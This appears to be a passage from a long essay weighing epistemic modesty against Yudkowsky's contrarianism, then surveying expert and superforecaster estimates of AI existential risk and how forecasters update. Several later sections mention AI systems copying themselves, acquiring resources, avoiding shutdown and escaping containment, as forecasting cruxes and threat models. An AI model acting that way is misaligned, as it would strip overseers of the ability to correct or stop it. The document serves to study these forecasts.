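The evidence since then is more mixed. Barnett's *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* argues that the new policy was less starkly beneficial than Yudkowsky claimed, though it doesn't call the policy a mistake. The bank's own review, published in December 2024, concluded that the easing had not been effective enough to anchor inflation at 2% (Kihara and Yamazaki, *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy*, 2024). Kihara also reports that research for the review found the stimulus had raised the level of GDP by 1.3% to 1.8% on average. Japan's economy produces between $4 trillion and $5 trillion a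 year, so the gain is very roughly $50 billion to $90 billion annually, which would take more than a decade to add up to the first trillion. Even that estimate may be generous, since the bank's studies generally favour its own past conduct, according to Bloomberg's *Japan stimulus staved off years of deflation, BOJ study says* (2024). If the bank never produced enough inflation to test Yudkowsky's advice properly, as his defenders can say, then the episode doesn't confirm the advice either.

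Some readers also doubted that the old policy was an obvious failure. A commenter on the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria* pointed out that between 1992 and 2007 Japan's GDP per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year, compared with 2.0% in the United States, and that Japanese unemployment never rose above 5.6%.

A modest person could have reached the same conclusion, which is a bigger problem for the example. Nobel laureates had criticised Japan's monetary policy, and earlier Japanese governments had pressed the bank to print more money. Someone using Lewis's method would probably have sided with economists who had a good record against the bank, even if they couldn't follow the economists' argument. Yudkowsky knows that his view had mainstream support. He replies that the bank persisted despite all this criticism, so nobody should be surprised when a respected institution gets something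 badly wrong. That is a fair point about institutions, but it doesn't show that an amateur can beat all the experts at once, because Yudkowsky had sided with one group of experts against another.

Yudkowsky's other example had no expert support. His wife had severe seasonal depression. Using a small lightbox for an hour a day hadn't helped, but winter sunshine in Chile had. He found no published study of much brighter indoor light, so he hung up 130 LED bulbs for about $600. Her symptoms mostly went away the first winter and partly the second, when she spent more time under fewer lights. He says he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for others.

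Lewis gives little weight to an experiment on one patient, but Yudkowsky didn't need to be confident that the doctors had missed something to try the bulbs. The couple had been considering spending winters in South America, so even a 10% chance that the bulbs would work was worth $600. When a test is cheap and failure does little harm, you can try your own idea while still believing that the experts are probably right.

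### "How are you better?"

Lewis accepts that experts are often wrong, but he asks anyone who rejects their view, "How are you better?" If political ideology distorts economics, an amateur who took up economics because of politics probably has the same bias without the training. If economists predict badly, an amateur who predicts no better still knows less than they do.

Even a bias that affects only the experts may not justify trusting your own judgment over theirs. Drug companies want favourable results whether or not a drug works, but those results are easier to get when it does, so their research can be badly skewed and still be a better guide than the opinion of an intelligent person who has read a lot. And if you could show that academic philosophers were hopeless on consciousness, the next people to consult would be thoughtful outsiders who had studied it. If they don't share your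 confidence, you still have a reason to be less confident.

In the comments on his essay, Lewis splits Yudkowsky's position into two claims. The first is that a reasonable outsider can do better than the experts in a fairly large number of cases, and the second is that outsiders can reliably tell which cases these are. The argument from incentives supports the first claim much more than the second. *Book review*, a blogger's post on Yudkowsky's book, largely accepts what he says about incentives but adds that people who claim to detect expert failures should have decent evidence that they are above average in the relevant skills.

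Yudkowsky has often heard the objection that any crackpot could say the same. In a later chapter he replies with an example about dreaming. Dreamers often believe they are awake, and people spend a third of their time asleep, so if you considered only your belief that you're awake, you might conclude that there was a 33% chance you were dreaming. But you have much more evidence than that, and you should use all of it, even though a dreamer could claim to have the same evidence. Similarly, he thinks someone who has studied probability and practised correcting their biases shouldn't judge their reliability by the average of everyone who thinks they reason well.

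He is right that you shouldn't ignore evidence about yourself, but that evidence varies in strength. You have overwhelming evidence that you are awake, whereas having studied cognitive bias is rather weak evidence that you understand monetary policy better than a central bank. A record of successful disagreements with experts would be much stronger evidence.

Lewis doesn't think the well-known contrarians have a record of being right more often than the experts. He compares the best of them to venture capitalists, whose bets pay off more often than chance would predict but still usually fail. Some may also just have been lucky, since people forget the equally bold contrarians who were wrong. A good contrarian's objection would lower Lewis's confidence in a consensus, but not enough for him to adopt the contrarian's view. Neither Lewis nor Yudkowsky counts the hits and misses, though, so both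 rely on impressions of which cases matter.

The researcher Carl Shulman took a position between Lewis and Yudkowsky in the comments on Lewis's essay. He thought Yudkowsky had had striking successes but tended to overestimate how dysfunctional institutions and academic fields are, and he wanted Yudkowsky to look harder for good reasons behind what experts do. Shulman thought Yudkowsky had done this for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where physicists publish their arguments and know each other's, but not for nutrition. There, Yudkowsky had endorsed a contrarian theory of obesity that he later counted among his bad mistakes.

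If you have an argument the experts haven't seen, Lewis again advises showing it to them. Until they respond, he thinks your credence should be your forecast of what they would believe after reading it, adjusted for people's tendency to overrate their own ideas. He also passes on a suggestion for settling the matter with a bet. A contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's work. If the expert's view moves substantially towards the contrarian's, the sceptic pays the fee. Otherwise, the contrarian does.

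A commenter on *Inadequate Equilibria*, relying on memory, said that the philosopher David Chalmers sent Yudkowsky's paper on decision theory to half a dozen leading specialists, and that none of them was impressed. A defender of Yudkowsky's approach replied that newer papers explained the theory better, and that new ideas can take decades to spread through philosophy. They sometimes do, but people whose ideas are wrong can also say that the experts will come round eventually, so this reply should be accepted only for a limited time.

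### Motives for modesty

Separately from his case against modesty, Yudkowsky has a theory about why it appeals to people. He thinks part of the appeal is "anxious underconfidence", a fear of failure out of proportion to its consequences. He describes someone who liked physics but had set out to become a nurse because they were certain they could do it. He sees a sign of this underconfidence when people predict that they will fail and won't check, even when checking would be easy.

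He calls the other part status regulation, an urge to put down anyone who claims more importance than their current status allows. He notices that people who attempt much more than is normal are often accused of overconfidence, while people who attempt too little are almost never accused of underconfidence. If the critics cared only about accuracy, he argues, they would object to both mistakes.

He deliberately left all this until the end of the book. He thinks it is bad form to explain why people hold a belief before showing that the belief is wrong, and a belief can be true even if people hold it for bad reasons. He wondered whether John had defended the Bank of Japan because it was powerful, and says he found writing the thought down distasteful.

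The warning is a good one, because motives for immodesty are just as easy to find. A commenter on that chapter noted that investors back founders who are sure of success and employers hire applicants who talk up their abilities, so people have an incentive to sound confident in their own opinions. Lewis says he objects to people being very confident about subjects they don't understand, not to a lack of respect for rank. *Book review* described anxious underconfidence as familiar from experience and status regulation as plausible but harder to detect, but still wasn't convinced that modesty is generally harmful. Timid and brash people may need opposite advice, but a person's temperament isn't evidence of whether the Bank of Japan was right.

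### Which experts?

Lewis concedes that modesty is hard to practise when nobody has clearly studied the question. He once estimated how many years of healthy life a doctor saves over a career, and thought he might be the world's leading expert because almost no one else had tried. In such cases he asks whether a crowd of equally reasonable people would agree with him if they looked into it, and he usually ends up less confident than his calculation alone would make him.

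Deciding whom to trust is harder when there are several rival groups of experts, as with the explosives specialists and the Manhattan Project physicists. The existence of God is another example. Most people believe in God, most philosophers don't, and most philosophers of religion do, perhaps because believers are more likely to choose that specialism. Lewis also considers someone asking astronomers, before rockets could reach space, whether space travel was possible. The astronomers agreed with early rocket scientists about how much acceleration a spacecraft would need, but the answer depended on whether anyone could produce it, and astronomers weren't experts on that. You already had to understand the problem fairly well to know that you should ask the rocket scientists instead.

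Lewis suggests some ways around this. You can see which group changes its mind when the two talk, or look at what a third party with access to both decided. For example, the American and German governments both took the physicists' view seriously. You can also work out for yourself which considerations bear on a question and defer only on how much weight each deserves. Still, he admits that this starts to look like studying the subject, and that it leaves plenty of room to fudge the answer.

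Shulman thinks the difficulty is more general, because you often can't know who your peers are until you have studied the details of the dispute. He challenged Lewis to give his credences on some awkward questions, expecting that Lewis would either give absurd numbers or have to abandon strong modesty to avoid them. Lewis gave credences of 0.1 for God's existence, 0.005 for the resurrection of Jesus, and one in a million for extrasensory perception.

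These numbers aren't absurd, but they are hard to get from modesty alone. A plain average of everyone's opinion would make God's existence likely. Yudkowsky once asked a defender of modesty why he didn't follow the majority on this, and the man replied "just no". Lewis has a better answer. He discounts most believers because they didn't reach their belief independently, and philosophers of religion because of how they chose their field. A modest person can make such corrections, but many people also pick up atheism from those around them, so somebody has to judge how much to discount each side.

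The resurrection is a more awkward example. Lewis's figures imply that even if God exists, there is only a 5% chance that Jesus rose from the dead, since the resurrection presumably requires a God. One of his reasons is that Christianity is a very small fraction of the possible forms of theism. This is an argument about religion, based on the number of possible gods. Modesty is supposed to be based on how many informed people hold each view, and Christians are the largest religious group in the world.

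Lewis allows that a small fraction of reasonable people believe in ESP. If one in ten thousand of the relevant experts had a credence of 0.5, a plain average would be at least 0.00005, which is fifty times his figure. He must be giving those people much less weight than the others, or combining opinions in a way that gives a few believers very little influence. Either may be sensible, and he had said that averaging was only an approximation. But those choices would be easier to make for somebody who already thought ESP was nonsense.

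So Lewis's credences seem to combine modesty with a good deal of his own judgment about whose opinions to discount. He accepts that you can't start from other people's opinions alone, since you need some view about who counts as an expert. This makes his disagreement with Yudkowsky smaller than it first appears. Both use their own reasoning to decide which experts to believe, but Lewis is much more reluctant to use it for anything else.

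### AI risk as a test

In 2017, a commenter on Lewis's essay raised AI risk as a case where modesty seemed to give the wrong answer. The commenter had heard AI researchers' arguments against worrying and found most of them very weak. Lewis replied that it was still right to move towards the more sceptical researchers' view, because people generally do better by following experts than non-experts. Another commenter thought AI researchers and effective altruists disagreed little in the first place. This commenter read a then-recent survey as showing that the researchers' probabilities were similar to those of effective altruists on many questions, but that the researchers were more inclined to ignore anything with less than about a 10% chance.

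Since then, many experts have become more worried about AI. In May 2023, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of other researchers and public figures signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who followed Lewis's advice could have changed their mind along with these experts, but later than someone who found the arguments convincing in 2015. Lewis admits that modesty causes this delay, but he thinks the delay is worth accepting because it also protects modest people from mistaken enthusiasms that experts never come to share.

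In 2015, Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference as a journalist and was alarmed to find so many people discussing AI. He then argued in Vox, in effect, that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from poverty and animal welfare. Part of his reasoning was very close to Lewis's. He thought that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists did, and insurers would be preparing for the shock, but neither was happening.

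In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says he was wrong. He now thinks those institutions were either worse at prediction than he had believed or had little incentive to try, which is roughly what Yudkowsky would have told him. He now trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI over a decade ago "much, much more". He discloses that he now works for the funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, which has long supported AI safety work, so he has some stake in the answer. He also notes that the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, got a lot badly wrong. A reader in 2015 had to decide which futurists to believe without knowing who would turn out to be right.

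The post started a debate on the EA Forum. One commenter, who had considered AI "a nothingburger" and a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 ludicrously optimistic, now accepted that the AI safety community had been right about the speed of progress. This inclined the commenter towards Matthews's view, regardless of what the community had done about the danger. The most persistent sceptic thought it was still fair to doubt effective altruism's shift towards AI safety, because there was no clear evidence that the community had changed the course of AI for the better. Films such as *2001* and *The Terminator* had already made the idea of dangerous AI familiar, and companies have commercial reasons to understand their own models. Another commenter thought the community might have made things worse by helping to found AI companies, which started the race earlier.

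Defenders listed safety institutes, independent evaluators and training programmes that people from effective altruism had helped to build. Another participant objected that the list didn't answer the sceptic's question, which was whether such things reduce the danger. One defender replied that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

That reply also limits what anyone can conclude about how dangerous AI is. Suppose that in 2015 you thought there was a 30% chance of very powerful AI this century, and a 10% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it arrived. Your p(doom) was 3%. If recent progress has raised the first number to 90%, your p(doom) should now be 9%, even if you have never deferred to anyone. But the 10% hasn't changed. Of two people who predicted in 2015 that AI would advance quickly, one who expected it to be quite safe has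 been just as right so far as one who expected it to kill everyone.

People who worried about AI and were right about its progress may still deserve some extra trust about its danger. They reasoned carefully about machines that didn't exist yet, when most people thought doing so was silly, and judging the danger takes some of the same skill. But the case for catastrophe also depends on claims that fast progress doesn't test, such as the claims that developers will fail to give very capable systems the goals they intend and that nobody will be able to contain those systems. We also can't learn much from the lack of a catastrophe so far, because most people who expect one expect it from more powerful systems than today's.

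People could also do useful early work without being sure they were right. In 2015, Matthews met Chris Olah, who was working on AI at Google and later did much to found the study of what happens inside neural networks. Under Lewis's approach, someone could have chosen that career while thinking the sceptical experts were probably right, because the work might still discover something important. A 5% chance that AI would transform the world within a few decades was a good enough reason for a few more people to study it. In 2015, Matthews mistakenly treated the experts' lack of interest as a reason to stop listening, when most of them had hardly looked at the question.

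## How far apart are experts on AI risk, and do they change one another's minds?

A newcomer who decides to defer to experts on AI risk still has to choose which experts. In recent years researchers have surveyed AI scientists, superforecasters and people who study existential risk professionally, and the median estimates of the risk range from well under 1% to 25%. Part of that range reflects real disagreement, and part comes from asking about different outcomes.

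### Similar questions, different answers

The best-known figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey in autumn 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers. This question had no deadline, yet the median was also 5% when the question covered only the next 100 years. Either the researchers expected any catastrophe to come within a century, or many of them were picking a round number.

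That 5% is now three years old. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the results of the last one came out only in September 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent in that round didn't expect AI to solve a famous open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That is a preference about policy, and a researcher could hold it whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%.

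If researchers expected slow progress when they gave their risk estimates, it matters a great deal how much the risk depends on speed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, that recruited 339 experts to make monthly forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, asked for the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. By 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can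 match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would provoke protective laws before a large one killed a tenth of humanity.

The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered the benefits of AI and produced no new risk estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. So the same people can expect rapid progress to be both more dangerous and much better for most people's health.

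These medians are harder to compare than they look:

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
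| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

AI could take control permanently without killing many people, which would count as disempowerment but not as a LEAP catastrophe. LEAP's figures are therefore not upper limits on existential risk, even though a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity falls far short of extinction. The safety leaders' 25% also covers dangers other than AI, and LEAP's forecasts give some idea of how much this can matter. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause, so AI accounted for about two-thirds of the danger. With slow progress, it accounted for only about 30%.

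Superforecasters evidently don't think AI is safe in general, and they can even be more worried than experts about smaller disasters. LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public.

In late 2025, the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 out of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if the world carries on as usual. They sound much more alarmed than anyone on LEAP, but their examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A bad financial crisis would meet that threshold, so their answers aren't comparable with p(doom) estimates, which are about the end of the world.

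Forecasts also depend on the format of the answer. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the odds of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage, but roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X". Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that nobody really knows how to get people to give good forecasts of very unlikely events. Practised forecasters are probably less easily swayed by format than the general public, but the result still casts some doubt on the difference between 0.38% and 3%.

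Even forecasting specialists can describe their results inaccurately. The Forecasting Research Institute's first LEAP report presented some answers as plain probabilities, although the question had asked forecasters to predict what the panel itself would later conclude. The institute revised the report, and a commenter on its *Introducing LEAP* thanked it for the change.

A newcomer could also ask a chatbot. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reported how 241 language models from 33 developers answered Grace and colleagues' question. The models' answer of 10% was twice the AI researchers' median. But language models learn from much of the same writing, including writing about p(doom), so their answers are far from independent.

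### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

Superforecasters and AI specialists might disagree so much only because they haven't heard each other's best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute reports that 169 people took part between June and October, some of them superforecasters and the others experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

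Participants worked first alone, then in teams with others from their own group, and then in mixed teams. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. They could not yet reward anyone for being right about 2100, so they also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, which they could check straight away.

The experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, six times the superforecasters' 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people within five years, the experts' 20% was only about twice the superforecasters' 9%. The ratio was largest for extinction from AI, where the AI specialists' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Individuals differed much more. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

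Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion. They write that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing clues about the distant future. It would be less puzzling if they were ordinary people who looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when events were unlikely to embarrass them soon. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk would be.

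The extreme long-run forecasts have a more charitable explanation. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable than people should be alarmed about 2100 and fairly relaxed about the next couple of years. The misjudgment of other people's views is harder to excuse. Someone who overestimates how many informed people share their worry will also underestimate how much epistemic modesty should lead them to revise their own view.

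### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust?

Lewis challenged anyone who rejects expert opinion to answer "How are you better?" The tournament's near-term questions allow a partial answer. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups' scores. Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

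Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, compared with 24.6% for experts. One of these results was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%.

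The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology, though. Their median forecast for the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which led to smaller errors on AI but larger ones on climate. Someone who deferred to specialists on every technology would therefore not have gained much overall.

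Individually, neither kind of forecaster beat a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, as expected from the argument for averaging, but the median still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of any of the long-term risks. Picking the best forecasters therefore wouldn't settle the argument, because they were as divided as the rest. Accuracy could still matter, since many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or numbers that move slowly, and such questions do little to separate good judges of AI from lucky ones. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial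 general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

In more recent forecasts of AI progress, the people who expected more of it have been more accurate. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, compared several groups' predictions with what happened in the following months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts had underestimated it less, and AI company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, which was more than most panellists forecast. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

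Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave a more than 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Their median forecasts of 2025 results on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. So people who worry about AI seem to have predicted its progress better than superforecasters did.

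As with the futurists whom Matthews came to trust, being right about the speed of AI progress is only part of being right about its danger. LEAP's forecasts give a rough idea of how large a part. An expert might agree with both LEAP medians, 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid, and for simplicity ignore anything in between. If they gave rapid progress a one in four chance, their overall estimate would be 4%. If events then persuaded them that the chance was three in four, their estimate would rise to 8%. On these figures, someone who had badly underestimated AI progress should double their estimate, but that alone wouldn't bring them near the safety leaders' 25%.

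### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Some critics of the tournament thought the participants hadn't engaged properly with each other's arguments, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. It used a method it calls adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The results appeared in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

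The organisers chose people whose views were as far apart as possible. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had eleven experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The gap between the groups is therefore much larger than that between a typical superforecaster and a typical expert.

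Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments weren't what had changed their minds.

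If everyone had accepted the equal weight view, the two groups could have met at 12.6%, the plain average of their starting medians, or at 1.8%, using the geometric mean of the odds. The choice of method hardly mattered for Adam and Beatrice's oak tree, but here one answer is seven times the other, so even people who agreed to split the difference could still have disagreed about which method to use.

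Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the result. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, according to the institute, and Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 hadn't. But a commenter on the EA Forum noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the point that group had put first in its own summary, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The omission is significant because people who think survival depends on a chain of unlikely steps will estimate a higher risk than people who think catastrophe does.

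Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions about the next few years whose answers would most change their estimates of existential risk by 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this a chance of about 1%. If it happened, their estimate of existential risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, they would only have to lower their estimate to about 0.09% to be consistent. The concerned group would also become less worried in that case, because AI would have improved for years without showing those abilities.

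Even so, one of the best cruxes would be expected to close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap. The institute notes that this is partly unavoidable, since people who expected a single question to bring them together would already disagree less. The concerned group's top questions were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways. News about the economy or most AI capabilities wouldn't have changed either group's views much, so the sceptics could be badly wrong in their benchmark forecasts and still feel that nothing important had changed.

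### Why they still disagreed

The two groups agreed surprisingly well on some major questions. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants 88%, that by 2100 someone would develop AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also fairly similar. Sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and concerned participants 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, a huge fall in population and very low wellbeing.

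Much of their disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A sceptic who expects four more centuries of human control can agree that AI is very dangerous and still put the risk by 2100 close to zero, so a single p(doom) with that deadline doesn't show how much of the disagreement is about timing.

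In making these forecasts, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

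One commenter on the EA Forum suggested that this was because anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, while a sceptic can just point out that it has never happened before. Another thought this explanation was probably right, but that a long argument about the future is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade a group of clever people chosen for their good predictions. This commenter added that AI safety researchers have more reason to be biased, since if they are right they are among the most important people in history, while superforecasters would lose little by admitting that the risk was 2% or 3%.

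The sceptics' reaction is evidence, and a modest person in the concerned group should have given it more weight than most of the group did. But how much weight it deserves depends on how the sceptics treat theoretical arguments in general. If even a good argument would not have moved them, we can learn little from their staying at 0.12% about whether the one they heard was good. A third commenter asked whether concerned people, for their part, trust arguments with many steps on every subject or only on AI. If it's only on AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Nobody has tested how either group treats such arguments on other subjects.

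### What does move people?

Field has a simpler explanation for much of the scepticism, which is that many experts don't know the arguments. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Others saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The clusters overlap, though. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

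Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. It could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship on the subject, and only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded.

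If ignorance were the main cause, reading the arguments should change experts' minds. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, three warning about advanced technology and one a news article that didn't mention extinction. Their views hardly changed, whichever text they read, though a five-minute excerpt is a weak test. Ignorance probably accounts for some experts' low estimates, but it can't account for those of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who had 80 hours to consider the arguments and could explain the concerned group's case.

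Newcomers are easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. At the event, Soares summarised the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, and Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. For their risk question, they followed Grace and colleagues' wording but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. This overstates the change, because the mean rose by only about six percentage points and 61% of people stayed in the same band.

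The more people already knew, the less they moved:

| How much they had heard before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is weak evidence about AI and only slightly better evidence about persuasion. The audience had chosen to attend, one of the two researchers was the speaker, and there was no comparison group. The 20% of experts who became less worried were two people. Still, newcomers are probably easier to persuade, since they have fewer earlier arguments to weigh against a new one. They also gained the most confidence, although they had spent only about an hour on the subject. An equally good sceptical speaker might have moved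 them just as far in the other direction, so a newcomer's independent impression may depend a good deal on whom they happened to hear first.

Experienced forecasters also change their minds, but slowly. In LEAP's eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists again forecast how important AI would be by 2040, having first done so the previous summer. They used Nate Silver's ten-level Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

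These changes are small given how quickly AI advanced over the nine months. 74% of participants ended up within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. But the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' averages roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. In the same wave, superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

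The two groups' forecasts converged more in those nine months than the tournament participants' forecasts had in four months of argument. People may change their minds more in response to events than to debate, at least when the events bear directly on the forecast. The panellists could also read each other's published forecasts, so part of the change may be deference. A higher score means only that AI will matter more, for good or ill. Most of the panel's experts, and an even larger share of its superforecasters, expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

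No series of similar events will show how likely extinction is, so people look for other evidence. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups hardly changed their views in response to each other over eight weeks. But one of the questions both groups found highly informative was whether their own peers' views on AI risk would change over time.

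## How does deference inside a community distort its estimates?

How much you can learn about AI risk from a change in your peers' views depends on why they changed their minds. If ten colleagues each study a new result and raise their estimates, that is good evidence that the risk is higher. But if one colleague raises an estimate and nine others defer to it, you have only one person's judgment, even though the two cases look the same from outside.

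### Counting Adam twice

Lewis concedes that modesty can lead to double counting, which means treating several opinions as separate evidence when they rest on the same source. Suppose Adam, Beatrice and Charlie are equally good judges of trees, and their independent credences that a tree is an oak are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.53. But if Beatrice hears Adam's view first, splits the difference and reports 0.6, the average of the three reports rises to 0.6, because Adam's opinion now has half the weight instead of a third.

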